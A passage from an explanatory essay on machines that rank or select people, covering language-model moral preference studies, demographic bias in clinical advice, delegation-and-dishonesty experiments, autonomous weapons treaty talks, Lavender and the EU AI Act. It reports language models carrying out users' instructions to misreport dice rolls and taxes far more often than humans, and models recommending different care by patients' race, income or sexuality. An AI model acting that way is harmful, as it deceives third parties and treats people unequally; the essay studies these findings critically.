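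The rankings may also be less consistent than they look. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for a certain flight, apartment or hotel. No single utility scale could reproduce the answers. Pricing a flight is different from valuing a life, and giving a price is harder than picking A or B. But a precise ratio like ten to one depends on a consistent scale, which a model can lack even when its simple choices are predictable.

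### Driving dilemmas and kidneys

In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), Kazuhiro Takemoto gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 written versions of the Moral Machine's scenarios. He used the same conjoint analysis as the human survey, so the models' weights can be compared with people's. Like people, the models broadly preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 departed from people in other ways. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme, so that a mild human leaning became a nearly fixed rule, much as the kidney program picked the slightly more popular patient every time.

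A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), covered more than 50 models. Large models were generally closer to human answers than small ones, but newer versions of a model weren't reliably closer than older ones. A carmaker that checked a model's priorities would therefore have to check them again after every update.

Zhijing Jin and colleagues translated trolley problems into more than 100 languages for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), and compared 19 models with people from the countries where each language is spoken. The models matched human opinion much more closely in some languages than in others. If a car used such a model, the driver's choice of menu language could in principle change whom the car spares.

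None of these models was driving a car. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that models often refused at first to answer Moral Machine dilemmas. A refusal is sensible in a conversation but useless in a moving car, so a company that wanted a language model to drive would have to train it to give some answer.

Allocating kidneys is a more realistic case, because patients' records already consist largely of text. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people who had chosen between imaginary patients. Their choices could look alike in easy cases, but differed sharply in cases where people disagreed with each other. People sometimes wanted to settle a hard case with a coin toss, but models rarely chose one even when it was an option. GPT-4o's perfect neutrality between countries was therefore not typical of language models. The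 risk is that a doctor sees a firm recommendation in a hard case that would have split a panel of people evenly.

### Changing only the patient's description

Doctors already ask language models for advice, so medical tests come closer to real decisions than exchange rates do. In the largest of these tests, Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 emergency cases and wrote 32 versions of each, changing the patient's race, income, housing, sexuality or other social details but none of the medical facts. Nine models produced more than 1.7 million answers.

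*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for some LGBTQIA+ groups than for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans significantly more often for patients with high incomes. The patterns appeared in all nine models, and neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines explained them.

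The same groups got faster care more often, which can help a patient, and more unnecessary procedures, which can injure one, so the results are not a simple ranking with rich people at the top. The models erred by changing the treatment based on a label when the illness was the same. The scans are closer to the feared outcome because hospitals have a limited number of scanners, so giving a rich patient a slot may take one from a poorer patient.

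*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models and found that the kind of bias depended on the model and the task. One of them, Qwen, suggested that women needed less pain medication than men. Sex and age can be medically relevant, so a difference isn't always a mistake, but people have long complained that doctors underestimate women's pain.

A smaller recent test found no such bias. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) asked models to score a patient's pain from a transcript with no information about how severe it was. Four models, including GPT-5.2, gave enough answers for a comparison, and none scored Black and White patients significantly differently. GPT-5.2 gave both the same score every time. The test covered one narrow question and, with only 18 to 46 pairs per model, could have missed a modest difference. Still, it suggests that demographic bias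 isn't unavoidable in language models.

The bias also appears outside medicine. Blandfort and colleagues gave models short stories that didn't reveal which of two people had done something bad, and made them name one. The models named the low-income person rather than the high-income one 68% of the time. A welfare office that used a language model to pick suspicious claims could repeat Sweden's problem without building a fraud model.

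### How people respond to a machine's moral advice

A biased ranking does less damage if people ignore it. Bigman and Gray found that people disliked machines making moral decisions but minded less when a machine only advised. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and others had Americans compare GPT-4o's answers to readers' dilemmas with those of The Ethicist, a *New York Times* advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated the model's advice, on average, as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

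The difference was small, and rating advice highly doesn't mean that anyone would follow it. The dilemmas were also the kind people send to a newspaper, about family and friends rather than who gets a hospital bed. But a reader who finds advice thoughtful has little reason to look for bias in it, and can't tell from a single answer that the next patient would have got a different one.

Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl measured influence more directly in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023). ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes against it. Participants read one of these answers before judging a trolley problem. Their judgements moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Most thought they would have reached the same judgement without the advice.

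So a person can follow a model's ranking while sincerely believing that the decision was their own. An administrator who asked a model for a second opinion would keep formal authority over the queue but might lose some actual control over it. But the experiment tested only a single piece of advice, so it can't show whether people come to rely on such advice more over time, which a slippery-slope argument would have to establish.

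### Delegation and dishonesty

People may also use a machine to do things they would be ashamed to do themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave 597 Americans a chance to cheat. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to let a machine report for them.

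| How participants controlled the reports | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

The researchers assigned people to these groups at random, so the method of delegation caused the differences. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were nearly the same. The likely reason for the differences is that "if the die shows one, report six" is plainly an instruction to lie, while turning a dial towards profit lets a person get the machine to misreport the roll without explicitly telling it to.

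The last figure rests on a strict standard, since only people who set the dial fully to accuracy counted as honest. Someone one notch away counted as a partial cheat, for a gain of about four cents. Even so, honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who had to spell out every lie, which suggests that delegation itself made cheating easier.

A similar case for machines that rank people would be a manager who would never write "put patients over 75 last" but would happily tell a program to free as many beds as possible. If older patients stay longer, the program may reach the same result, and the manager can truthfully say that nobody mentioned age. This comparison is an inference from a dice game, and people may be more careful with patients than with small sums of money.

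Köbis and colleagues also let people write instructions in ordinary language. In the dice game, people were not significantly more likely to ask machines to cheat than to ask other humans. In a second task, where they declared earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines. The difference in obedience was larger. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the dice game.

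Critics of slippery-slope arguments often overlook that people can slow the slide by refusing orders. A clerk told to sort claimants by sex may object, leak the order or quietly do something else, and an official who replaces the clerk with a model loses that check. The models in these experiments were from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may refuse more often.

Other experiments found no moral decline. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people handed about 41% of their decisions to a model when others couldn't tell, but were no less generous towards a model that someone had chosen to use than towards one assigned at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group had to contribute money to avoid a shared loss.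 Committing to a plan in advance may help people who want to cooperate, much as vague goals help people who want to cheat. In both the tax task and the written version of the dice game, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time.

### What developers tell models to do

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should treat similar cases consistently and avoid discrimination and unjustified bias. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes fair and equal treatment among the values Claude should weigh. These principles clearly count against trading ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they don't settle which of two patients should get a bed they both need, because fairness might mean deciding by need, waiting time or a coin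 toss.

The dishonesty experiments suggest that general principles may not be enough. A reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity stopped GPT-4 from cheating in most cases, but three other models mostly kept cheating in the dice game. Only an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked well on all four. By analogy, a hospital might need to tell a model not to use sex or nationality when it ranks patients on a particular waiting list, and then check whether it follows the instruction.

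Developers can also retrain a model. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match how a simulated citizens' assembly split its votes between pairs of outcomes. On new questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. A language model played the citizens, six for each question, using American census data, so the result is weak evidence of what a real assembly would want. Even so, it shows that a ranking nobody chose can be changed. Somebody would have to choose the replacement, which raises the same problem of public surveys and how to weight them.

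### A slope or a shared bias

Most of these experiments examine a model at a single moment. They can reveal a bias, but a causal slippery-slope argument needs evidence that using a machine for one purpose makes a worse use more likely later. For example, GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities came from its training and would have been the same if no self-driving car had ever counted pedestrians.

Shared bias is a serious problem in itself. Suppose a patient visits three clinics, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly putting her at the back of the queue. If their mistakes are independent, all three will do this 0.8% of the time. If they all use the same model, and it makes the same mistake each time, all three will do it 20% of the time. Switching to another supplier's model may not help much, because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, so institutions could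 share a prejudice without copying each other.

The strongest case for a causal slope is that one step can make the next cheaper or easier. In Volokh's example, street cameras made face recognition cheap to add, but somebody still had to buy the software and win a vote. A clinic that pays for a language model to write letters can have it rank patients by typing one more sentence, so a single employee could take that step without asking anyone. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. The best way to find out would be to follow a group of offices from the day they first get a model and record what staff ask it to do.

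The dishonesty experiments support one step in a slippery-slope argument by showing that vague delegation can cause people to request things they wouldn't do openly. But the experiments last a few minutes and don't test whether someone who delegates a small wrong today will delegate a larger one next month. The other step is the reuse of past decisions. If a clinic trains its next model on rankings that staff approved without much thought, an accidental preference could become official practice, and later staff would mistake it for a deliberate policy.

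## Proposals to keep some decisions from machines altogether

In the dice experiments, an explicit ban worked better than a general reminder about honesty. Some critics of delegation want equally explicit rules against giving certain decisions to machines, however well the machines perform. Weizenbaum wanted this for psychotherapy. Germany's ban on personal features is milder, since it lets a car act and only limits the factors it may use.

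### No machine may decide to kill

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. As Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains, the person who switches it on may not know which target it will hit, or when and where. A drone whose pilot chooses every target from a distance is not autonomous in this sense. An autonomous weapon needs only a sensor and a description of what to attack; it doesn't need AI.

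Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, brought the dignity argument to the Human Rights Council in 2013. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and should not have power over human life and death. The argument can be set out like this:

1. Killing someone respects their dignity only if whoever decides on it has considered whether this person must die.
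2. A machine can match a person to a profile but can't consider the matter in this sense.
3. So a machine that selects a person to kill wrongs them, even if a soldier could lawfully have killed them.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that even enemies in war owe each other some recognition as persons, and that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. He accepts that this depends partly on what a society takes the use of robots to mean.

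The first premise fits ordinary warfare badly. A gun crew that shells a map reference doesn't consider anyone in particular, and few people think that this alone makes shelling wrong. Amanda Sharkey concludes in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that autonomous weapons do offend against dignity in several ways, but so do other weapons, and she advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. A defender of the argument can answer that the gunner could at least have learned who was there and refused to fire. That difference is real, but it turns the argument into one about the chance of mercy, which many soldiers never get to use.

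In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser doubt that anyone can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so they doubt that a machine could copy it. They also argue that even a machine that always chose correctly would lack something. They imagine a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of an ethnicity he hates. He obeys every law of war and kills only enemy soldiers. Most people still find his conduct disturbing, and Purves and his colleagues think this is because he acts for the wrong reasons. A machine has no moral reasons at all, so its killings would have part of the same fault.

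The comparison is weaker than it first seems, because people may be reacting to the racist's vile motive, which a machine lacks. Purves and his colleagues claim only that the machine's decisions are deficient in one respect, so they could still be better in others. If a robot would spare ten civilians whom a well-meaning soldier would kill by mistake, the soldier's good reasons are little comfort to the civilians' families. The argument would also count against a car that chooses whom to hit, because the car has no moral reasons either.

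Sparrow's earlier article *Killer Robots* (2007) is about who can be blamed when a weapon that learns for itself commits what would be a war crime. Its programmers may not have been able to predict the act, the commander did not order it, and punishing the machine is pointless. Sparrow compares using such weapons to sending child soldiers into battle, since children also act with some independence but can't bear full responsibility. A legislature could close much of this gap in responsibility by making the commander answer for whatever the weapon does. Commanders would then be taking a risk, and whether that is fair depends on how much they knew about the weapon.

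### Whether robots might obey the laws of war better

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks an outright ban on autonomous weapons might lead to more civilian deaths. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target, and that it won't panic or take revenge. He cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

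Formosa and Ryan describe a design Arkin proposed for armed robots, in which the rules of war constrain what the robot may do. A separate part of the program can change those constraints in response to the results of an action, but only to make them stricter. This guards against one kind of slope, because the robot can't learn to fire more readily. It doesn't prevent an army from installing looser constraints to begin with.

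Arkin's claim is about what robots might one day do, and he has supported a moratorium until they can do it. The International Committee of the Red Cross is sceptical. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it observes that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane wars, while today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation. The devastation may reflect what commanders chose to bomb, so it doesn't refute Arkin, but it does show why a lower error rate isn't enough. Suppose soldiers unlawfully kill someone in 10 of every 1,000 engagements and robots in 4. If robots are so cheap and so safe for the side using them that an army fights 3,000 engagements instead of 1,000, the unlawful killings rise from 10 to 12.

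Missile defence is the hard case for a complete ban. Since 1980 the US Navy has fitted ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without further orders. A missile that appears 20 km away and flies at 800 metres a second arrives in 25 seconds. A sailor might approve one shot in that time, but probably not a dozen at once, so refusing to let the gun fire on its own would mean accepting that some ships will sink.

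The Phalanx gun kills nobody when it destroys an uncrewed missile, so a rule against machines that decide to kill can allow that use. The rule is harder to apply when the gun's radar picks up a crewed aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both airmen. Soldiers were operating the battery, so the machine did not act alone, but the case shows that a rule about what a weapon may attack depends on how well the weapon can identify its targets.

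### The Red Cross's line

The ICRC wants to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* quotes ICRC legal official Cordula Droege, who asks for "red lines that should never be crossed". One would ban weapons whose effects are too unpredictable, and another would ban weapons that target people directly. States would restrict other autonomous weapons by type of target, area, duration and scale.

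The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would bar states from developing or using a system that is triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. Autonomous weapons that remained lawful could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus carrying troops. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, and a machine might strike it after it has gone back to carrying commuters.

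| Weapon | Could it kill people? | Under the ICRC's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at uncrewed missiles | Rarely | Allowed, with limits |
| Drone that finds and attacks tanks | Yes, the crews | Allowed, with limits |
| Drone that attacks buses carrying troops | Yes | Banned |
| Sentry gun that fires at anyone who crosses a line | Yes | Banned |

The second row shows that the dignity argument supports a different line from the ICRC's. The crew of a tank die without anyone having considered them, just as the person in front of the sentry gun does. The working paper's main reason for treating the two cases differently is that a machine is much less likely to make an unlawful mistake about a tank. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which machines could hunt people without seriously endangering civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. This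 is a good reason for the line, but it depends on what machines can recognise. If a robot became better than a soldier at noticing a raised white cloth, the reason would weaken without any effect on the dignity argument.

The ICRC also makes a causal slippery-slope argument. If armies develop autonomous weapons that target people, police forces may start using them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals may acquire them too. The ICRC cites experience with other weapons, which is the kind of evidence LaFollette asks for. But landmines and rifles spread because they were cheap and simple, and some autonomous weapons might not be.

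### Thirteen years of talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. By July 2026 a group of government experts had a draft that the International Committee of the Red Cross considered a sufficient basis for a treaty. The draft would have prohibited weapons whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit. But it did not ban targeting people, and states had dropped an earlier clause that would have let autonomous weapons target only objects that are military by nature.

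The text became weaker in September. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending it and removed a requirement that a person check targets chosen by AI before a strike. But in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to an ICRC statement reported in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

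The convention's review conference began in Geneva on 16 November. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

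Magnus Løvold, who works for the advocacy group Lex International and wants a treaty, describes the last night of the talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the proposal was for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, the prohibitions and restrictions had gone, and states were only going to "elaborate" an instrument, which they have until 2028 to do.

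The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called this a failure, while Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Her view has some merit, because the experts' task has expanded. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, they were previously asked to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature. They must now produce the instrument itself, and may recommend that it be binding. But Russia and the United States keep their veto, and nothing in November suggests that either will give up much by 2028.

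The argument for regulating autonomous weapons soon is also a slippery-slope argument. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International calls for new law before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". This is plausible because an army that has bought thousands of autonomous drones and trained its soldiers to rely on them loses more from a ban than one that hasn't. The ICRC's favourite precedent is the protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before they came into wide use. It shows that an early ban is possible, but armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers because they had other ways to disable a soldier. They have no equally good substitute for a drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

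States that want a ban could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as supporters of a cluster munitions ban did in 2008. A majority could then agree on strong rules. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the countries most able to build the weapons.

### Sex and age as signs of a target

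The best-known account of a machine that picks out people to kill is about Lavender, an Israeli army system that isn't an autonomous weapon. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *‘Lavender’: The AI machine directing Israel’s bombing spree in Gaza*, published in +972 Magazine in April 2024 and based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at its peak marked 37,000 people as suspects. The army approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases suggested that it was right about 90% of the time. Officers then often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure that the target was a man.

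The Israeli army denies this. It says it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It also says analysts examine each target independently. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the system.

If the officers' account is right, they used a target's sex to catch mistakes. They believed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name on the list had to be an error. The check could not catch men who had been marked wrongly. If Lavender marked 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 were women, removing the women would leave 80 innocent men among 980 targets. The error rate would fall only from 10% to about 8%. The check would save an innocent woman with a suspicious phone record from being bombed, but not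 an innocent man with the same record.

The check also did not protect women in general. Two of the sources said that early in the war the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, often by bombing his home at night. The army says it assesses expected civilian harm separately for each target. Such a limit would be offsetting in the German commission's sense, and people rather than Lavender would have set it.

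Abraham's sources said much less about age. An older practice that needed no AI used both sex and age. In 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in *The New York Times* that American officials counted all men of military age killed in a drone strike zone as combatants unless later intelligence proved them innocent. Men of fighting age are more likely to be fighters, so this is a prediction, not a judgement that their lives are worth less. But the effect on a man of 25 who happened to live near a militant would have been much the same either way.

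The American case is evidence against the claim that machines introduced sex and age into targeting. The Lavender account does support the narrower claim that people kept less of a say in decisions as they grew used to the machine. One officer described checking the system's suggestions properly at first and later checking only for a man's voice. But pressure to find targets quickly was intense in those months and could have caused the same decline.

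A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not have covered Lavender as Abraham describes it, because people authorised each strike. The requirement that American and Russian delegates removed in September would have been more relevant, although a 20-second check by a person could, in a sense, have met it. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that Israel and the United States have used AI targeting for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran. A treaty that covers only autonomous weapons would therefore leave out much of the influence machines already have on who is killed.

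### No machine may act where the ethics is disputed

In the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Susan and Michael Anderson proposed keeping people in the loop wherever the ethics is disputed, which would cover many decisions besides killing. GenEth, a program they described in 2014, follows the same idea by deriving principles from cases in which ethicists agree on the right answer.

The best argument for keeping disputed questions away from machines is about scale. If half of all doctors would favour a younger patient and half would favour whoever has waited longest, some patients of each kind get treatment. A program used in every hospital would favour the same side every time, as happened in the kidney simulations. Leaving the decision to doctors preserves a rough, unplanned compromise between the two views.

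How much the principle rules out depends on how much people disagree about. Formosa and Ryan think the lack of universal agreement is a weaker objection to moral machines than it seems. Killing for fun is wrong on every plausible moral theory, and there is broad agreement on the rules of war and the main principles of medical ethics. But people who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it. Nearly everyone accepts that an attack must not cause excessive harm to civilians, but the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths shows how differently people may understand "excessive".

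The most direct objection is that refusing to act also determines who is harmed. If Lin's car does nothing because people disagree about whether to hit the girl or the grandmother, it hits both. If an allocation program doesn't assign a liver, the liver helps nobody unless a doctor steps in. The Andersons would let the doctor decide, which is feasible because a donated liver stays usable for several hours. But when the car does nothing, it is carrying out a programmer's earlier decision to stay on course.

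A machine also cannot be neutral about a disputed feature. Surveys conflict, for example, on whether people want cars to favour the young, so either using or ignoring age favours one side of the dispute. By contrast, the surveys show broad support for treating men and women equally, so a car could justifiably ignore sex on almost any reading of the principle.

Someone also has to decide how much disagreement makes a question disputed. If one dissenter is enough, that dissenter has a veto, and the talks in Geneva show that such a rule can block a popular proposal. If a 90% majority settles a question, the principle protects minorities poorly and would have let a machine enforce many popular prejudices of the past.

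A narrower version withstands these objections better. The machine could discard any option that every side considers worst and leave the rest of the choice to people or to chance. Those who would save the girl, those who would save the grandmother and those who would toss a coin all prefer one death to two. They therefore agree that the car should swerve, and choosing the direction at random would save one person without taking a side about age. This version is still not completely neutral, because some people think it is worse to steer into someone than to let the car run on.

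### No general scoring of people

The EU's AI Act contains a ban that is already law. Article 5 prohibits certain uses of AI outright, and since 2 February 2025 these have included social scoring. A system falls under the ban if it meets both of these conditions:

1. It evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
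2. The resulting score leads to bad treatment that is either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Lavender.

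The best argument for such a ban comes from the political philosopher Michael Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983), which predates it. Walzer held that different goods should be distributed for different reasons, such as medical care by need and university places by talent. He thought inequality in one area was tolerable as long as it didn't determine a person's standing in all the others. A general score carries inequality from one area into the others, because someone who is late with the rent may then wait longer at the clinic and lose a place at a good school. The Chinese city of Rongcheng ran such a scheme, in which residents started with 1,000 points and gained or lost them for many unrelated kinds of conduct, but China has never had the single national score that many foreigners imagine.

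The ban still permits a great deal. According to a preliminary passage of the Act, it should not affect lawful evaluations for a specific purpose. An EU country could probably use the British liver score, because it uses medical facts to distribute medical treatment. The Austrian job forecast would probably be allowed too, because it drew mostly on data about work and was used only to decide on support in finding work. The Dutch SyRI system comes closest to what the ban covers, because it combined records from several parts of people's lives.

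Under European Commission guidelines from February 2025, a welfare agency may not estimate a family's risk of fraud from a spouse's nationality or from behaviour on social media, and a life insurer may not set premiums using unrelated spending data from a customer's bank. The guidelines allow an insurer to charge a driver more because a device in the car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate.

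That last example is hard because data from an unrelated part of life can predict well. In 2007 the US Federal Trade Commission found that scores based on credit history were effective predictors of car insurance claims. Banning these scores makes careful drivers with good credit pay somewhat more, but it also prevents insurers from charging someone more because they fell into debt after an illness. Walzer's argument explains why this might be worth the cost, though a person who has never been in debt might reasonably disagree.

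The ban would also miss the case that started the worry, a self-driving car that ranks two pedestrians by age. The ban covers only evaluations made over a period of time, whereas the car would rank the pedestrians in a fraction of a second and not use the result again. That case needs a separate rule, which the EU has in its vehicle regulation. A hospital that put every patient over 75 last would probably fall outside the ban too, if it used only medical records. The Act forbids a single score used across different fields, but leaves machines that rank people separately in each field to discrimination law and its own milder duties.

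### What a clear line gains and costs

In theory, an official who judged each proposed use of a machine on its merits could do better than any of these bans. She would permit a gun that shoots down missiles and forbid one that shoots at people. Whether she would do better in practice depends on how often her judgments are right.

Suppose companies and armies propose 100 uses. Thirty would each bring a benefit of 10, and seventy would each do harm of 20. A complete ban yields zero. An official who judges 90% of the cases correctly approves 27 good uses and 7 bad ones, for a net benefit of 270 − 140 = 130. If she is right only 80% of the time, she approves 24 good uses and 14 bad ones, and the result is 240 − 280 = −40. In general, with accuracy a, the net benefit is:

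300a − 1,400(1 − a)

This is zero when a is about 82%. If each bad use did harm of 100 instead of 20, she would have to be right about 96% of the time to do better than a ban. The numbers are invented, but they show that a bright line makes sense when the harm is large, good uses are few, and the people who would judge the cases often make mistakes.

Proponents of slippery-slope arguments add that the person approving uses may become less accurate over time, because each approval sets a precedent for the next applicant, and the applicants have better lawyers than the people the machine would rank. If she approved 90% of the good uses but grew less cautious and came to approve 30% of the bad ones, the net result would be 270 − 420 = −150. A ban avoids this drift as long as it stays in force.

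A line can be useful even when its position is somewhat arbitrary. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of poison gas. Enemies can settle on "no gas" without negotiating, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much, where and against whom. The same reasoning favours a ban on weapons that target people over a rule that they must be accurate enough, because two armies will never agree on what is accurate enough, and each will suspect the other of cheating.

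Schelling's argument requires that each side can see whether the other has crossed the line. A soldier knows when the enemy has used gas. But a software update can allow a drone that needed a pilot's approval to attack without it, and Anews notes that public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. The ICRC's rule about targets has a practical advantage here, because an outsider can more easily tell whether a weapon struck a radar or a farmer than who decided to strike.

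Bright lines still require judgement, since somebody must decide what "unrelated" means in the AI Act, or whether a pick-up truck with a machine gun bolted to it is military by nature. But these questions are narrower than whether a use is acceptable overall, and a court that answers one of them badly does less damage. A ban can also give officials more time to assess other uses, because it already excludes the worst ones.

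A ban mainly harms people who would have benefited from what it forbids, and they are usually hard to identify. If Arkin is right that robots could kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a ban on robots that target people would lead to more civilian deaths every year. A treaty could limit this harm by requiring states to review the evidence every ten years, but arms manufacturers would then know when to have their evidence ready.

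## Human review as the limit on delegation

Most lawmakers who worry about machines judging people allow it as long as a person approves the decision or can overturn it. Human review is a barrier of the kind Volokh describes, and it works only if officials don't automatically approve whatever the machine recommends.

### What it takes to be in control

People who debate autonomous weapons often call for "meaningful human control", but for years nobody defined it precisely enough to guide an engineer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two necessary conditions for it. They start by observing that a person can be present without being in control. Someone who only presses a button when a light comes on affects what happens, but has no information to base a decision on.

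Their first condition, tracking, is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. If those facts were different in a morally important way, the system would behave differently. They give the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by looking for snow in the background. It gave the right answers without tracking the animals, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

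The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

Both conditions can fail with a person behind the wheel, as in the 2018 Uber crash. American investigators found that the car had detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. Uber's engineers had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second, in case of a false alarm, and relied on a human operator to step in. Police found that the operator's phone was streaming a television show.

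Everyone involved had a reason to stop for a woman crossing the road, but the software didn't respond to that reason in time, so tracking failed. Whether tracing failed is less clear. The operator knew she was responsible for watching the road, but may not have understood how badly the software handled pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The engineers were better placed to understand the software, but they were counting on her. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who are accountable for its use.

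Control in this sense doesn't require a person to approve each act. A driverless car could track lawmakers' reasons by reliably following traffic law while its passenger slept. A city could also give such cars separate lanes, so they never met cyclists. This is useful for emergencies like Lin's, when nobody has time to decide.

But neither condition prevents a machine from ranking people by age or sex. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. If a hospital manager programmed software to put women last, knew what it would do and accepted responsibility for it, the software would be under her control. The conditions only rule out that outcome when nobody has understood it and taken responsibility for it. They are still useful, because a preference in a network's learned weights could put women last without anyone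 realizing it.

It also matters whose reasons the machine tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can perfectly track the reasons closest to it and still miss more distant ones. A program that frees hospital beds by neglecting old patients may do exactly what its manager asked while failing to track the reasons lawmakers had for banning age discrimination.

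### The law on machines that decide alone

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises with safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 has stricter rules for sensitive data, which doesn't include age or sex.

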